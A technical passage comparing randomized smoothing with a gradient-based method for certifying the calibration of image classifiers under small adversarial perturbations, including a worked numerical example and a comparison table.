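*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the scores directly, without a slope. It combines limits on the logits with limits on the softmax to prove a worst-case Brier score for each image. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, 100 test images per dataset, and changes of up to about four brightness levels per pixel.

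### Comparison with smoothing

Fillioux and colleagues do not cite Emde and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024. They also write that randomized smoothing gives no guarantees on confidence, although Kumar and colleagues had derived such guarantees in 2020.

| | Certified calibration by smoothing | CalCErt |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | Smoothed classifier | Original network |
| Assumptions | Valid certificates for each label and confidence | The slope at one point holds throughout the ball, and an attack changes accuracy no more than sampling error would |
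| Proved under attack | Worst-case Brier score, apart from sampling failures | Nothing, unless the assumptions hold |
| Estimated | Worst-case ECE for the dataset (the ACCE) | Worst-case calibration error in each narrowed bin |
| Main cost | 100,000 network runs per image, then minutes for the solver | One forward and one backward pass per validation image |

Smoothing could also supply the missing proof for a single bin. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gives the same 200 predictions as the worked example. At R = 0.1, ignoring sampling error, the mean bound keeps a confidence of 0.85 between 0.80 and 0.89, so the mean confidence can shift by at most about 0.05. All the averaged scores stay above one half, so the class with the highest average and the accuracy cannot change. The gap between confidence and accuracy for these 200 images therefore cannot exceed about 0.10 under any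 permitted attack.

Without its Hoeffding term, the gradient method gives an unproved estimate of 0.07 for the same images. The proved figure would take 20 million runs of the network, while the estimate takes 200 forward and backward passes.
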